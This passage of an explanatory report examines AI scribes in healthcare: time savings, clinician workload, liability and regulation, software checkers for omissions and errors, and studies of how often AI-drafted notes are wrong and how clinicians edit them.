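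Clinicians might also spend the saved time seeing more patients. In the study by Rotenstein and colleagues, those with a scribe saw about half a patient more per week, although none of the five institutions required them to book extra visits. A clinician with 28 half-hour appointments a week, close to the average before the scribe was introduced, would save about 23 minutes of record time, and half an extra visit would take up 15 of those minutes.

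Some clinicians in the Reddit discussions feared that managers would deliberately fill any time saved with more work. One predicted that administrators would increase caseloads, while another preferred seeing more patients to searching through charts. Atiku and colleagues propose that hospitals measure how long checking takes before they count the saved time as spare capacity.

### Whether the work gets lighter or only changes

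An AI scribe that saves clinicians little time could still help them if checking notes is less tiring than writing them. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) reviewed 21 studies with 2,885 participants, including 13 studies of ambient scribes. All 21 used established questionnaires on workload or burnout, but the review could combine only two or three studies for each outcome.

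Clinicians reported 1.29 standard deviations less effort with a scribe (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 2.16) and felt less rushed. Their odds of burnout were about half as high (odds ratio 0.47, confidence interval 0.25 to 0.86). Mental demand and documentation time also appeared lower with a scribe, but the estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect.

The average result may not hold in another hospital. Gong and colleagues calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the effect in a new setting would probably fall. For burnout, the interval for the odds ratio was 0.06 to 3.82, which includes both a large benefit and substantial harm. Most of the evidence comes from volunteers who started using scribes early, and most studies had no control group and lasted only a few months.

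None of the 21 studies used a validated instrument to measure the effort of checking directly. Gong and colleagues therefore cannot tell whether AI reduces mental work or moves it from writing to checking. The lower effort scores are some evidence of a real reduction, since clinicians who rate their work after several weeks with a scribe should count any checking they do. But the scores would also fall if clinicians checked very little, and none of the studies that could show this tested how many errors clinicians caught.

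The results for decision support were more mixed. In one study, clinicians' workload scores rose from 43 to 57 out of 100 after a children's emergency department introduced AI alerts for sepsis. In another, radiologists took 23.1 minutes to read prostate scans with AI, compared with 15.7 without it, but their reported workload did not change significantly. Two tools tested in simulations reduced workload. Gong and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence for both decision support and imaging as very low.

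### Authority and liability

A clinician may be free to reject an AI recommendation but face extra work and possible liability for doing so. In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) describe an endocrinologist who uses ultrasound to examine a lump in a patient's thyroid and thinks it is a harmless cyst. An AI tool marks it as highly suspicious for cancer. Accepting the result could lead to an unnecessary biopsy. To override it, the endocrinologist has to document the decision, justify it and reassure the patient. If the lump turns out to be cancer, the endocrinologist may also be liable for the delay.

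More training might help the endocrinologist judge the lump, but it would not make the two choices equally easy. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that relying on clinicians to catch AI errors shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, who already have limited time and attention for their patients.

Clinicians can often correct a single AI-written note but cannot fix the system that produces the errors. A doctor might delete the same examination that never happened from drafts every day without being able to change the software or the appointment schedule. Atiku and colleagues recommend that hospitals name someone to receive reports of repeated errors and require that person to respond. Enough reports should lead to changes in the workflow, staffing or use of the tool. They compare this with systems that collect reports of side effects from medicines.

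It remains unclear who would be legally liable for an error that a reviewer misses. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine*, an article that uses diabetes as its example, sets out three possibilities. The physician might be responsible as the final decision-maker expected to verify the output. A healthcare organisation might share liability if it used an untested tool, trained staff inadequately or provided too little oversight. The developer could be liable if the system was flawed. The article calls for guidance on dividing responsibility fairly.

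Oversight asymmetry can exist even when liability is clear. A hospital might have a policy that makes the doctor who signs a note solely responsible for it, but give that doctor only 30 seconds to read it.

### What the law requires of a reviewer

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed requirements, but they apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, adds that these people need the technical means to adapt or switch off the system.

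Many scribes fall outside these rules. Atiku and colleagues explain that a tool is high-risk if it counts as a medical device that needs assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that certifies products, and that generating clinical text is not enough on its own. Software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment is more likely to meet this condition than a scribe that only summarises a conversation.

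The duties are also not yet in force. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The later date applies to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Two US state laws ask for less:

| Law | When it applies | What the reviewer must do | Competence | Time |
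|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | High-risk systems | Oversee the system and override or stop it when necessary | Required, with training and authority | Not specified, though "support" could include it |
| Texas SB 1188 (2025) | Practitioners who use AI for diagnosis or treatment recommendations | Review all records created with AI, following the state medical board's standards for records | Must act within the scope of their licence | Not specified |
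| California AB 3030 (2024) | Clinical messages to patients written by generative AI | Read and review the message if the provider wants to omit a notice about AI | Must be a licensed or certified provider | Not specified |

It is unclear whether the Texas law requires review of notes from a scribe that only records a consultation, because the duty to review appears in a section on AI used for diagnosis. The California law covers messages to patients, not notes in general, and it lets a clinic send an unreviewed message if the message says that AI wrote it and tells the patient how to reach a person. This gives clinics a reason to have someone review each message, but not to give that person more time to do it.

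None of the three laws sets a minimum time for review or requires access to the recording. A licence shows that someone is qualified to practise but does not show that they can find errors in AI text. The European rules come closest to addressing oversight asymmetry because they require both competence and authority, but they will probably not cover most of the notes that clinicians sign.

### When the reviewer does not know what to look for

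Supporters of training can reply that protected time is of little use to a reviewer who doesn't know what to look for. An inexperienced student might even spend the extra time polishing sentences that were already correct.

Atiku and colleagues largely accept this point. They treat expertise as part of the capacity to verify, and say that links to the source help only a reviewer who can interpret what they show. People in the Reddit discussions also found AI text easier to check when they knew enough to recognise a gap or an implausible statement. Under this framework, then, a lack of skill could be the main problem.

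Which shortage matters more depends on the reviewer. Suppose a draft contains ten errors, spread evenly, and the reviewer has time to check only half of it against the transcript. These invented figures show the average number of errors that two reviewers would find:

| Reviewer | Half the draft checked | Whole draft checked | Half the draft checked after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced: recognises 80% of the errors in the part checked, or 90% after training | 4 | 8 | 4.5 |
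| Novice: recognises 20% of the errors in the part checked, or 80% after training | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Experienced reviewers gain far more from extra time than from training, and the reverse is true for novices. A hospital that offered only a course or only longer appointments would therefore do little for one of the two groups.

The calculation assumes that both reviewers choose at random which half to check. In practice, an experienced clinician would probably begin with medicines and warning symptoms, so skill can make up for some of the missing time. Skill is much less able to make up for missing information. The clinician in the rehabilitation unit knew which question to ask about the anticonvulsant but could not learn from the summary whether the patient had had a seizure.

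## The case for having software do more of the checking

Even with longer appointments and access to the recording, clinicians would still have to compare drafts with sources many times a day. The laboratory experiments on vigilance suggest that people do such work unreliably, especially when errors are rare. Supporters of the fourth view therefore want software, which does not get tired or bored, to compare every draft with its source and point the clinician to likely errors.

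### Three ways for software to check

The most common method is an LLM judge, a language model that checks another model's output. It receives the transcript, the draft and an instruction, such as to flag anything the transcript does not support. It returns a verdict or a score, and the draft is flagged if the result crosses a set threshold. *VeriFact* (2025) describes a more detailed version for summaries of patients' records, which splits the summary into single claims, labels each one as supported, not supported or not addressed by the record, and gives a reason. In the invented telephone call about back pain, this kind of judge should flag the examination because nothing in the transcript supports it.

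A fact search works in the opposite direction, from the source to the draft. The software first lists the important facts in the source without using the draft, then checks the draft for each fact in turn. The caller's weight loss would be on the list, and the software would report it as missing.

The model that writes the text can attach a verbatim quotation from the source to each statement, and an ordinary text search can confirm that the quotation occurs there. The clinician then compares the statement with the quotation instead of searching the whole transcript. This would work well for the paracetamol line, where "two 500 mg paracetamol tablets" would appear next to a dose of 500 mg. It could mislead on the naproxen line, because "I'll add naproxen" is a genuine quotation that stops just before the GP changes their mind. Quotations also don't help the clinician find omissions, because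 there is no statement to attach them to.

### Why judges miss omissions

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (August 2026), Fox, Markham and colleagues tested whether LLM judges can find omissions at all. They built 500 pairs of notes. One note in each pair was complete, as far as they could establish from the transcript, and the other was a copy with a single error. A fact was missing from 298 copies, and the other 202 had something added or altered. Removing a fact was hard because notes contain repetition. Of their attempts to delete every trace of a fact, 44% failed their checks, mostly because the fact was still somewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally.

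They compared eight judge designs, all using the same GPT-family model. The designs differed in whether the instruction mentioned missing information, whether the judge gave a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and whether it judged each note once or eight times. When the error was an addition or alteration, the designs ranked the faulty copy below the sound one in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting each tie as half a correct ranking. For omissions, the range was 50% to 63%, compared with 50% expected by chance.

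A clinic has only one version of each note, so Fox and colleagues also measured how well the judges separate faulty notes from sound ones. They used AUC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen faulty text worse than a randomly chosen sound one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best design had an AUC of 0.811 for wrong statements and 0.575 for omissions.

Those two figures come from different material. The first is from MEDEC, a collection of clinical texts in which physicians had labelled the errors, and the judge had no transcript to compare them with. The second is from notes that Fox and colleagues built. The gap also appears within their own notes, where the same design correctly ranked 93.9% of the pairs with additions or alterations but 63.4% of those with omissions. They repeated part of the test with a Gemini-family model and found the same gap, though one of the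 two designs they tried was better at flagging single notes.

Telling the judge to look for missing information did not solve the problem. With that instruction, two designs that answered yes or no flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the complete ones. Fox and colleagues think this is because the question "is anything missing?" gives the model nothing specific to check.

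### What improved detection

Software got better at detecting omissions when it had to list the facts in the transcript and look for each one in the note. Fox and colleagues did this in two ways. Their pipeline extracts the facts, grades how serious it would be to lose each one, checks for each separately and flags the note if any critical fact is missing. It caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete notes. The other method gives one model a single long instruction to do the same thing and lets it reason before answering. It caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones.

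The list alone accounted for about a third of the improvement in ranking pairs, and requiring a separate answer for every fact accounted for the rest. If the software averages those answers into a score, complete notes get 0.953 and notes with an omission get 0.929, because one missing fact among about 38 hardly changes the average. A rule that responds to any missing critical fact avoids this problem.

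The pipeline names the missing fact and shows the clinician the passage in the transcript, at a cost of about 45 cents a note. The single instruction costs about five cents but produces only a score, so the clinician knows that something may be missing but not what it is.

Fox and colleagues disclose that they build evaluation tools commercially. They did the study at their company, Composo, and designed the pipeline themselves. The lead author, a physician, reviewed ten disagreements between the pipeline and an ordinary judge without knowing which method had given which answer, and sided with the pipeline every time. Their commercial interest could favour a finding that standard judges fail and a new product is needed. However, one of the judges that failed came from their own production system, the cheaper method caught more omissions than their pipeline, and they have released the test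 notes and instructions. The gap between detecting wrong statements and detecting omissions is therefore more convincing than the exact performance of either remedy.

Better detection of omissions can also mean worse detection of false statements. When Fox and colleagues used the pipeline's facts to rank pairs with an added or altered statement, the pipeline got only 66% right, because a false statement does not remove any true fact. A hospital that used the pipeline would also need an ordinary judge.

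### Finding what a discharge summary leaves out

A hospital record is much longer than a transcript, and most of it does not belong in a summary. Software therefore needs a way to decide which missing facts matter. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) taught a model what clinicians usually include, using summaries that clinicians had already written. Their data came from 5,000 hospital admissions at one academic medical centre.

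For a new patient, OmitEHR splits the notes into sentences and estimates how likely a clinician would be to include the content of each one in the summary. It keeps the 100 highest-ranked sentences. A language model then checks whether the draft covers them, and the software shows the clinician any that the draft leaves out. The process takes under 20 seconds and costs between 3 and 13 cents a summary.

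Lin and colleagues used 25 summaries written by Gemini 2.5 Pro to test a system that finds possible omissions. The system used a trained model to decide which sentences were important, while a comparison system used GPT-5 mini. Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked possible omissions for each summary without knowing which system had found them.

| Verdict on 250 candidates from each system | OmitEHR | Language model only |
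|---|---|---|
| At least one clinician called it a meaningful omission | 56.4% | 33.2% |
| Both did | 28.4% | 6.8% |

A clinician opening an OmitEHR list of ten possible omissions would find, on average, about three that both reviewers thought meaningful, three they disagreed about and four that neither thought meaningful. Software cannot simply be right or wrong about the disputed omissions, because experienced clinicians disagree about what a summary needs.

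The study did not measure how many omissions OmitEHR missed, because the clinicians would have had to read about 580 sentences for each admission. Neither clinician had treated the patients, and each candidate came with a short explanation written by a language model, which could have influenced the clinicians' judgments. The study also included no deliberately unimportant candidates to show how readily they would agree with any suggestion. Because the model is trained on clinicians' summaries, it would also learn to treat patients' social circumstances as unimportant if doctors at that hospital routinely left them out.

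### Flagging the faulty note and clearing its twin

*Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (Zhang and Beheshti, 2026) uses a paired test to identify models that catch errors only because they flag nearly every note. Each model checks a note containing an error, such as a wrong diagnosis, and separately checks the corrected version. It gets credit only if it flags the first and clears the second. Random guessing would succeed on 25% of pairs.

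They tested 15 open-weight models, which hospitals can run on their own computers, on notes in English, Chinese and Japanese:

- Qwen 3 in three sizes
- Llama 3.1 in two sizes and Llama 3.2 in one
- Gemma 3, MedGemma and UltraMedical in two sizes each
- Mistral 7B, Phi-4-mini and MediPhi

Thirteen models averaged below 25% on the paired test. The largest Qwen model did best, at 28.0%, followed by the larger UltraMedical model at 25.7%. The smaller Gemma 3 model flagged 94.2% of the faulty notes but cleared only 7.2% of the sound ones, and it got both notes in a pair right 4.6% of the time. On one English test set, the three models with the highest F1 scores, a common measure of detection, had the lowest scores on the paired test, so F1 would have been a poor basis for a hospital's choice of checker.

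When a model flagged both notes in a pair from that test set as wrong, it had usually cited the sentence with the error in the faulty note. In an average of 38% of these pairs, it also cited the corresponding sentence in the corrected note. This suggests that such models may be better at finding sentences worth checking than at deciding whether they are wrong.

Current commercial models can probably do better than these results. In Zhang and Beheshti's test on one of the English sets, GPT-5 mini got 42.3% of pairs right and the best open-weight model got 24.3%. The task was also harder in one respect than checking a scribe's draft, because the models had no transcript and had to judge each note from medical knowledge. All the errors were substitutions, so the test did not cover omissions.

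### When a quotation supports only part of a claim

Clinicians can make the final judgement from quotations only if the quotations contain enough evidence. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 222 invented questions about heart disease and diabetes, providing relevant sections of clinical guidelines with the questions. The models had to attach a verbatim quotation to every claim. This task is closer to decision support than to writing notes.

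The models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4; Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5; DeepSeek's V4 Flash and V4 Pro; Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.8 Flash; and GLM-4.7 Flash, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Eleven of the 14 gave genuine quotations for at least 90% of their claims, but far fewer claims had quotations that supported every detail. Claude Opus 5 gave genuine quotations for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. GPT-5 mini had the highest share of fully supported claims, at 78.3%.

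In one answer, Claude Opus 5 recommended low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication. The quotation gave the same dose and purpose but no starting time. A reader who saw the matching dose could easily assume that the quotation covered the timing too.

Much of the missing evidence was in the guideline sections that Claude Opus 5 had received. When another model searched those sections, the share of Claude's claims with full support rose to 85.1%. The problem was therefore mostly incomplete quotation rather than invention. Zhang and colleagues also improved most models' results by explicitly telling them to support every point. They caution that a fully supported claim can still be wrong, for instance if the guideline is out of date.

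The way software displays sources may also help. In a user study outside medicine, *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) found that people checked summaries faster and more accurately with a guided layout that linked claims to source passages than with a plain linear display.

### What a reviewer faces when many flags are false

The August 2026 study also tested both methods on 261 notes from the three commercial scribes in the companion census. Of these notes, 87 had a confirmed omission. Both methods caught more omissions than on the specially built notes, but false-alarm rates rose to 22.4% for the pipeline and 44.2% for the single instruction. These false-alarm rates are upper limits, because the census panel may have cleared some notes that contained omissions it did not count.

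Suppose a clinic produces 100 drafts and 20 of them leave out something important. At the rates that Fox and colleagues measured, the clinicians could expect roughly these results:

| Method | Drafts flagged correctly | Drafts flagged wrongly | Omissions with no flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline, rates from built notes | 5 | 2 | 15 |
| Single instruction, rates from built notes | 7 | 5 | 13 |
| Pipeline, rates from real scribe notes | 10 | 18 | 10 |
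| Single instruction, rates from real scribe notes | 17 | 35 | 3 |
| Single instruction, real notes, stricter threshold | 6 | 4 | 14 |

The fourth row looks best for safety, but it gives the clinicians 52 flagged drafts with no indication of what is missing. If rereading each one against its transcript took three minutes, the task would take more than two and a half hours. The average saving of 50 seconds a note, calculated earlier from the study of five academic centres, would offset only 83 minutes of that. Each of the pipeline's 28 flags identifies a specific fact, so if a clinician could settle each one in half a minute, they might take 14 minutes in total. That assumes the flag identifies the right fact, which it did in about three-quarters of the flagged real notes that had a confirmed omission.

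Flags also become less trustworthy as scribes improve, even if the checker stays the same. If only five of the 100 drafts had an omission, the checker using the single instruction without the stricter threshold would flag about four of them correctly and 42 sound drafts wrongly. Only about one flag in eleven would be right, which would give clinicians good reason to start dismissing flags quickly.

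### Whether clinicians would trust the checker too much

The main objection to software checkers is that clinicians who trust a fluent draft may also trust a draft with no flags. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias has led people in aviation and monitoring tasks to overlook problems that a system failed to flag. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of software auditing, summarises earlier research in which frequent false alarms led people to stop using an aid. A checker can therefore make clinicians both too trusting of unflagged text and too dismissive of flags.

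Quotations may carry a similar risk. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that physicians tended to rely on advice that appeared to be supported by citations, even when the advice was wrong. This result is based on few decisions.

The closest test of whether flags make clinicians stop looking for errors themselves is a small one in *CARE* (2026), which describes software that flags likely hallucinations and omissions in medical summaries. Three clinicians reviewed summaries with and without the flags, in random order. They read the source, highlighted important sentences that the summary had left out, and edited the summary. All three highlighted more true omissions when they had the flags. The average increase was 9.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

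This is mildly reassuring, but the three clinicians were co-authors of the paper and presumably knew what the software was for. They were also in an experiment about omissions, which would keep most people looking for them. Even with the software's flags, they removed or rewrote 56% of the hallucinated sentences and left the rest. A stronger test would use clinicians who have had the checker for several months, plant errors that it does not flag, and compare how many of those errors they catch with and without it.

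### What the clinician still has to do

Someone has to decide whether each flag is right and whether the missing fact matters. The software's own grading is a weak guide to whether it matters. The physician on the August 2026 study regraded ten facts that the pipeline had rated critical. He agreed about only one at first, and about six after considering more of the context. He thought all ten were clinically relevant, but a clinician in a hurry would need to know which six to deal with first.

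Errors that the software doesn't flag are harder to find. Both methods in that study nearly always failed when a fact was missing from its proper section but appeared elsewhere in the note. The pipeline flagged none of 57 such notes, and the single instruction flagged four. For instance, an allergy might be missing from the allergy section but appear in a sentence about the choice of antibiotic. The software finds it there and passes the note, but a colleague who looks only in the allergy section will miss it.

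Comparing a note with the transcript also cannot recover anything that nobody said, such as the cancer that the Toronto doctor and patient both knew about. In the call about back pain, a fact search could report the weight loss and a judge could flag the examination, but both might miss that hay fever came first.

Fox and colleagues suggest that clinicians read these parts of a draft most closely before they sign it: allergies and medicines, any examination that the consultation could not have included, the patient's identity where the record does not fill it in, the diagnosis the clinician gave aloud, and plans that the draft records as already carried out. A clinician could check these before opening the flags. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people relied less on an AI's recommendation when they had to decide for themselves before seeing it.

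## How often AI-drafted notes are wrong, and how much clinicians correct

The choice between the four views depends partly on how often drafts contain errors and how many of those errors clinicians already correct. If clinicians corrected nearly all the important errors before signing, hospitals would have little reason to pay for courses, longer appointments or checking software. If they don't, the choice also depends on the kinds of error. Software finds a wrong dose more reliably than a missing symptom, so a high share of omissions would leave more of the checking to people.

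Researchers have counted errors in AI-drafted notes many times, with very different results. They know much less about how often clinicians correct those errors. Hospitals can measure how much text clinicians change, but this does not show whether they changed the text that was wrong.

### A count of errors in three scribes

Fox and colleagues' study of three commercial scribes, which supplied several of the earlier examples, provides one of the most detailed recent counts of errors. In June and August 2026, the researchers used the scribes to produce notes on 142 consultations. These comprised 57 recordings of British clinicians with actors as patients, 45 simulated American outpatient visits, and 40 scenarios that the researchers wrote themselves. One product wrote two versions of each note, so the study covered 565 notes.

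AI models counted the errors. Claude Opus 5 read every note twelve times, looking for one known kind of failure on each of eleven readings and for anything else on the twelfth. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 important enough to pursue. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, a model from another company, then separately judged each of those against the full transcript. Both were told to reject a possible error if there was any defensible reason to, and a third model settled disagreements. This left 618 confirmed errors in 177 notes (31.3% of all notes, 95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%).

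The 618 include duplicates, because different readings could find the same error. Fox and colleagues estimate that there were about 265 distinct errors, although another way of grouping them gives between 352 and 529. The five largest groups account for just over half of the 618:

| Kind of error | Confirmed errors | Estimated distinct errors | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies and medicines | 111 | 47 | The patient takes ibuprofen for period pain, but the note lists nifedipine, a blood pressure drug that nobody mentioned |
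| Invented name or sex | 93 | 49 | The patient's name is inaudible, and the note gives it as "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug |
| Missing diagnosis | 53 | 32 | The clinician suggests gastroenteritis, but the note has only the advice that followed |
| Invented dates | 44 | 20 | "Yesterday" becomes 9 August 2026 |
| History written up as an examination | 42 | 13 | A telephone call produces a list of examination findings |

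All the missing diagnoses came from one product. All three products recorded planned tests as already done, in a smaller group of 32 cases. In one, the patient still had to book a heart tracing with reception, but the note listed it as done by the clinic that day.

Some of these errors would be less common in a hospital where the scribe has access to the patient's record. None of the three products had a record, so they had no reliable source for a name they could not pick up from the audio. Excluding the invented identities and dates lowers the share of faulty notes to 24.8%. That figure assumes a record would have prevented every error of those two kinds and no others.

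The rate of faulty notes also depends on the mix of consultations. In 30 of their own scenarios, Fox and colleagues planted details that scribes tend to mishandle, yet these scenarios had the lowest rate, at about 17%, compared with 43.4% for the British recordings and 28.3% for the American visits. The three products had rates of 21.3%, 40.4% and 42.3%, but this is not a fair ranking because the product with the lowest rate received written transcripts, while the other two received audio.

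Two clinicians checked samples of the possible errors without knowing which ones the models had confirmed. The study's physician author judged 20 of 21 confirmed errors genuine, and a clinician with no other part in the study judged 12 of 12 genuine. However, they also judged all 13 rejected errors in their samples genuine, bringing the total to 45 of 46. The models may have flagged very few false errors, or clinicians may tend to agree when asked to confirm a problem, but these checks cannot show which explanation is right.

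Fox and colleagues' commercial interest matters here too, because a high error rate could help sell their evaluation tools. They did not use their own product to count errors, and they have published their instructions, the model versions and the evidence for every confirmed error. But they have not named the scribes or released the notes, so others cannot recalculate the results for each product.

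The study also had no notes written by clinicians, so it cannot show whether AI scribes make more errors than doctors do. In a scribe vendor's study that Fox and colleagues cite, reviewers recorded hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the notes that physicians wrote for the same visits. Some of the physicians' "hallucinations" may have been things they saw or thought but did not say aloud, which reviewers could not confirm from the conversation alone.

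### Why the same notes can be 28% or 97% faulty

To test how much their method affected the result, Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 rejudge 1,295 of the possible errors, taken from a sample of 115 notes. This time, the model had to keep a possible error if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or debatable. The notes, transcripts and settings stayed the same.

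| Who judged, and how strictly | Possible errors confirmed | Notes with at least one confirmed error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model settling disagreements | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient towards possible errors | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing one instruction raised the share of faulty notes from about 28% to 97%, and switching to a different model while keeping the strict instruction roughly doubled the 28% share.

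For example, reviewers can disagree about whether text under the wrong heading is an error. A strict reviewer can argue that the note still contains the fact, while a reviewer preparing the note for signature would want to move it. In the sample, the strict panel confirmed 4.3% of the possible errors of this kind, and Claude Opus 5 confirmed 88.5% of them under the second instruction.

The two rates reflect different standards for how serious and how certain an error must be before it counts, and neither is the true rate. The second review kept all 134 errors that the strict panel had confirmed and added 889 more. The two clinicians accepted every rejected item they saw, so doctors' own standard may be closer to the second review's, at least for errors the models had rated as important.

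Published rates also use different units. Kuhn cites one study that found at least one error in 70% of draft notes, and another in which scribes omitted or got wrong 26.3% of the key clinical elements. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor-linked study in which doctors found hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences. This rate can't be compared directly with the 70% because a note has many sentences. If hallucinations occurred at random in 1.47% of sentences, about 45% of notes with 40 sentences would contain at least one.

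Hospitals need to know how suppliers calculated their error rates before comparing them. NHS England tells organisations that adopt an AI scribe to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions, but there is no agreed way to calculate one. Fox and colleagues describe a supplier that reported capturing 90.2% of relevant items but counted an item as missing only if the gap was major or critical.

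### Why omissions dominate some counts

Omissions made up between 54% and 86% of errors in three earlier audits that Fox and colleagues compare with their own. In the count of errors by three scribes, omissions made up 23.1%, less than wrong statements (33.5%) and additions (29.3%).

The figure for omissions is low even though Claude Opus 5 proposed 1,284 possible omissions, more than for any other specific kind of failure. The strict panel confirmed only 6.1% of these, compared with 24.6% of possible fabrications. A reviewer can confirm a fabrication by searching the transcript and finding nothing. To confirm an omission, the reviewer must also decide that the note should have included the fact, and a strict reviewer can nearly always find a reason why the note could leave it out.

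Fox and colleagues had a model re-examine 40 of the rejected omissions. In 26 cases, the original objection was that the fact was unimportant or that this kind of note did not require it. In ten, the fact appeared elsewhere in the note, and in one, the transcript did not contain it. Only three looked like omissions the panel should have confirmed, and the study's physician author disagreed even about those.

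The human reviewers in the earlier audits decided for themselves what a note should contain, and they probably expected more. Their strictness does not explain the whole gap, however, because the products also differed. In one audit, the same reviewers found that omissions made up 83% of one scribe's errors and 54% of another's. Another of the audits gave transcripts to ChatGPT instead of testing a commercial scribe.

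The results are more similar when researchers count the notes that contain errors instead of the errors themselves. Fox and colleagues confirmed at least one omission in 15.4% of the notes in their study. In a pilot at the University of California, Davis, physicians reported an omission in 18% of the drafts they rated.

### What physicians found in their own drafts

The Davis pilot ran in July and August 2024, so its scribe was about two years older than the ones that Fox and colleagues tested. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) report in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* that 31 physicians used the scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts from their own clinics. Besides the omissions, the physicians found hallucinations in 11.5% of the rated drafts. In 9.3%, the draft wrongly included something from the conversation or credited it to the wrong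 person, and the physicians judged 1.1% to be biased. Altogether, 32% of the rated drafts had at least one of these problems.

The physicians also rated how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it, from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent). Nineteen drafts, or 5.3%, contained an error rated 4 or 5. One told a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin, which was not the physician's plan. Another wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes, and a third left out a CT scan that the physician had discussed. If the rated drafts were typical, the pilot would have produced about 400 drafts with an error this serious.

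The 32% is close to the 31.3% that Fox and colleagues found, but the two figures measure different things. The Davis physicians relied on what they remembered and what they would have written, and half of the ratings came more than about four hours after the visit. They could report only the errors they noticed. They were also volunteers, and most rated fewer than the 20 drafts the hospital had asked for. Their figures are more useful for showing which errors worry the doctor who saw the patient than for estimating the total number of errors.

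A study in the US Veterans Health Administration compared notes written by 11 AI scribes and 18 people from recordings of five simulated primary care visits. The people included physicians, pharmacists and nurse care managers, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them.

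The human notes scored higher than the AI notes for all five visits. The largest gap was for a patient with acute low back pain, where the human notes averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the AI notes 20.3 (HealthDay, 2026). The AI notes were weakest on thoroughness, organisation and usefulness. According to NEJM Clinician, two of the recordings had accented speech, one had background noise, and in another the patient and clinician wore masks. The human note-takers worked from the same recordings, but their notes were finished, while clinicians had not yet corrected the AI drafts.

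*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* found the opposite. On a version of the same scale, AI notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 and clinicians' own notes averaged 34.6. This was the small trial described earlier, but its notes came from real appointments, where clinicians had to look after patients while they wrote. The scale may also be unreliable. Fox and colleagues cite a study of 220 emergency department notes in which two raters' scores were almost uncorrelated (0.07).

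### How much text clinicians change

In the Davis pilot, the vendor also measured how much physicians edited 960 notes. It calculated the number of words they added, replaced or deleted as a percentage of the words in the final note. The median was 9.0%, or about 18 words in a 200-word note. Physicians left 143 notes (14.9%) unchanged.

Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. The median was 8.3% in family practice and 34.4% in otolaryngology (ear, nose and throat medicine), although the otolaryngology figure comes from only 21 notes. A specialty's percentage could be high because the scribe made more errors in that specialty, or because its doctors prefer a different style of note.

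Two studies from the University of California, Irvine, compare AI drafts with final notes. The first, *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), matched sentences in 62,811 pairs of draft and final sections, such as the history or the plan. Clinicians deleted 216,199 sentences (about 3.4 per section), reworded 52,542 (about 0.8) and added 165,939 (about 2.6).

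These figures suggest much heavier editing than at Davis, but the methods differ. The software at Irvine counted a heavily rewritten sentence as one deletion and one addition. A minority of clinicians who replaced whole sections may also have raised the Irvine average, while the median at Davis describes a typical note.

Zhou and colleagues examined whether clinicians make drafts sound more or less certain by searching for 536 hedging terms, such as "may" and "likely". In the text they reworded, clinicians removed 6,990 of these terms and added 10,381. Their rewording made 3,440 sections less certain and 2,516 more certain. Their most common substitution was to replace "likely" with "possibly".

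Some of these edits probably corrected a diagnosis that the draft had stated too firmly. Others may reflect habit or caution about lawsuits, since clinicians in earlier interviews described phrases like "low suspicion" as legal protection. Without the recordings, nobody can tell which version was closer to what the clinician thought during the visit. The edits show that many clinicians read at least parts of their drafts closely enough to adjust a single word.

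Clinicians can also make a draft worse. The second study, *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), searched 66,297 pairs of draft and final sections for 251 terms that can stigmatise patients. At least one term appeared in 21.4% of the draft sections and 24.0% of the final ones. Clinicians removed at least one such term from 3,307 sections but added at least one to 5,453.

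The percentages probably overstate the problem, because the list includes words that are often neutral in medicine, such as "control" and "failure". Clinicians most often added "states" and "apparently", which can imply doubt about what the patient said but don't always. They added clearly judgemental terms much less often ("unreliable" 13 times and "poor historian" 11 times). Even so, a hospital that counted every edit as a correction would count some new problems as improvements.

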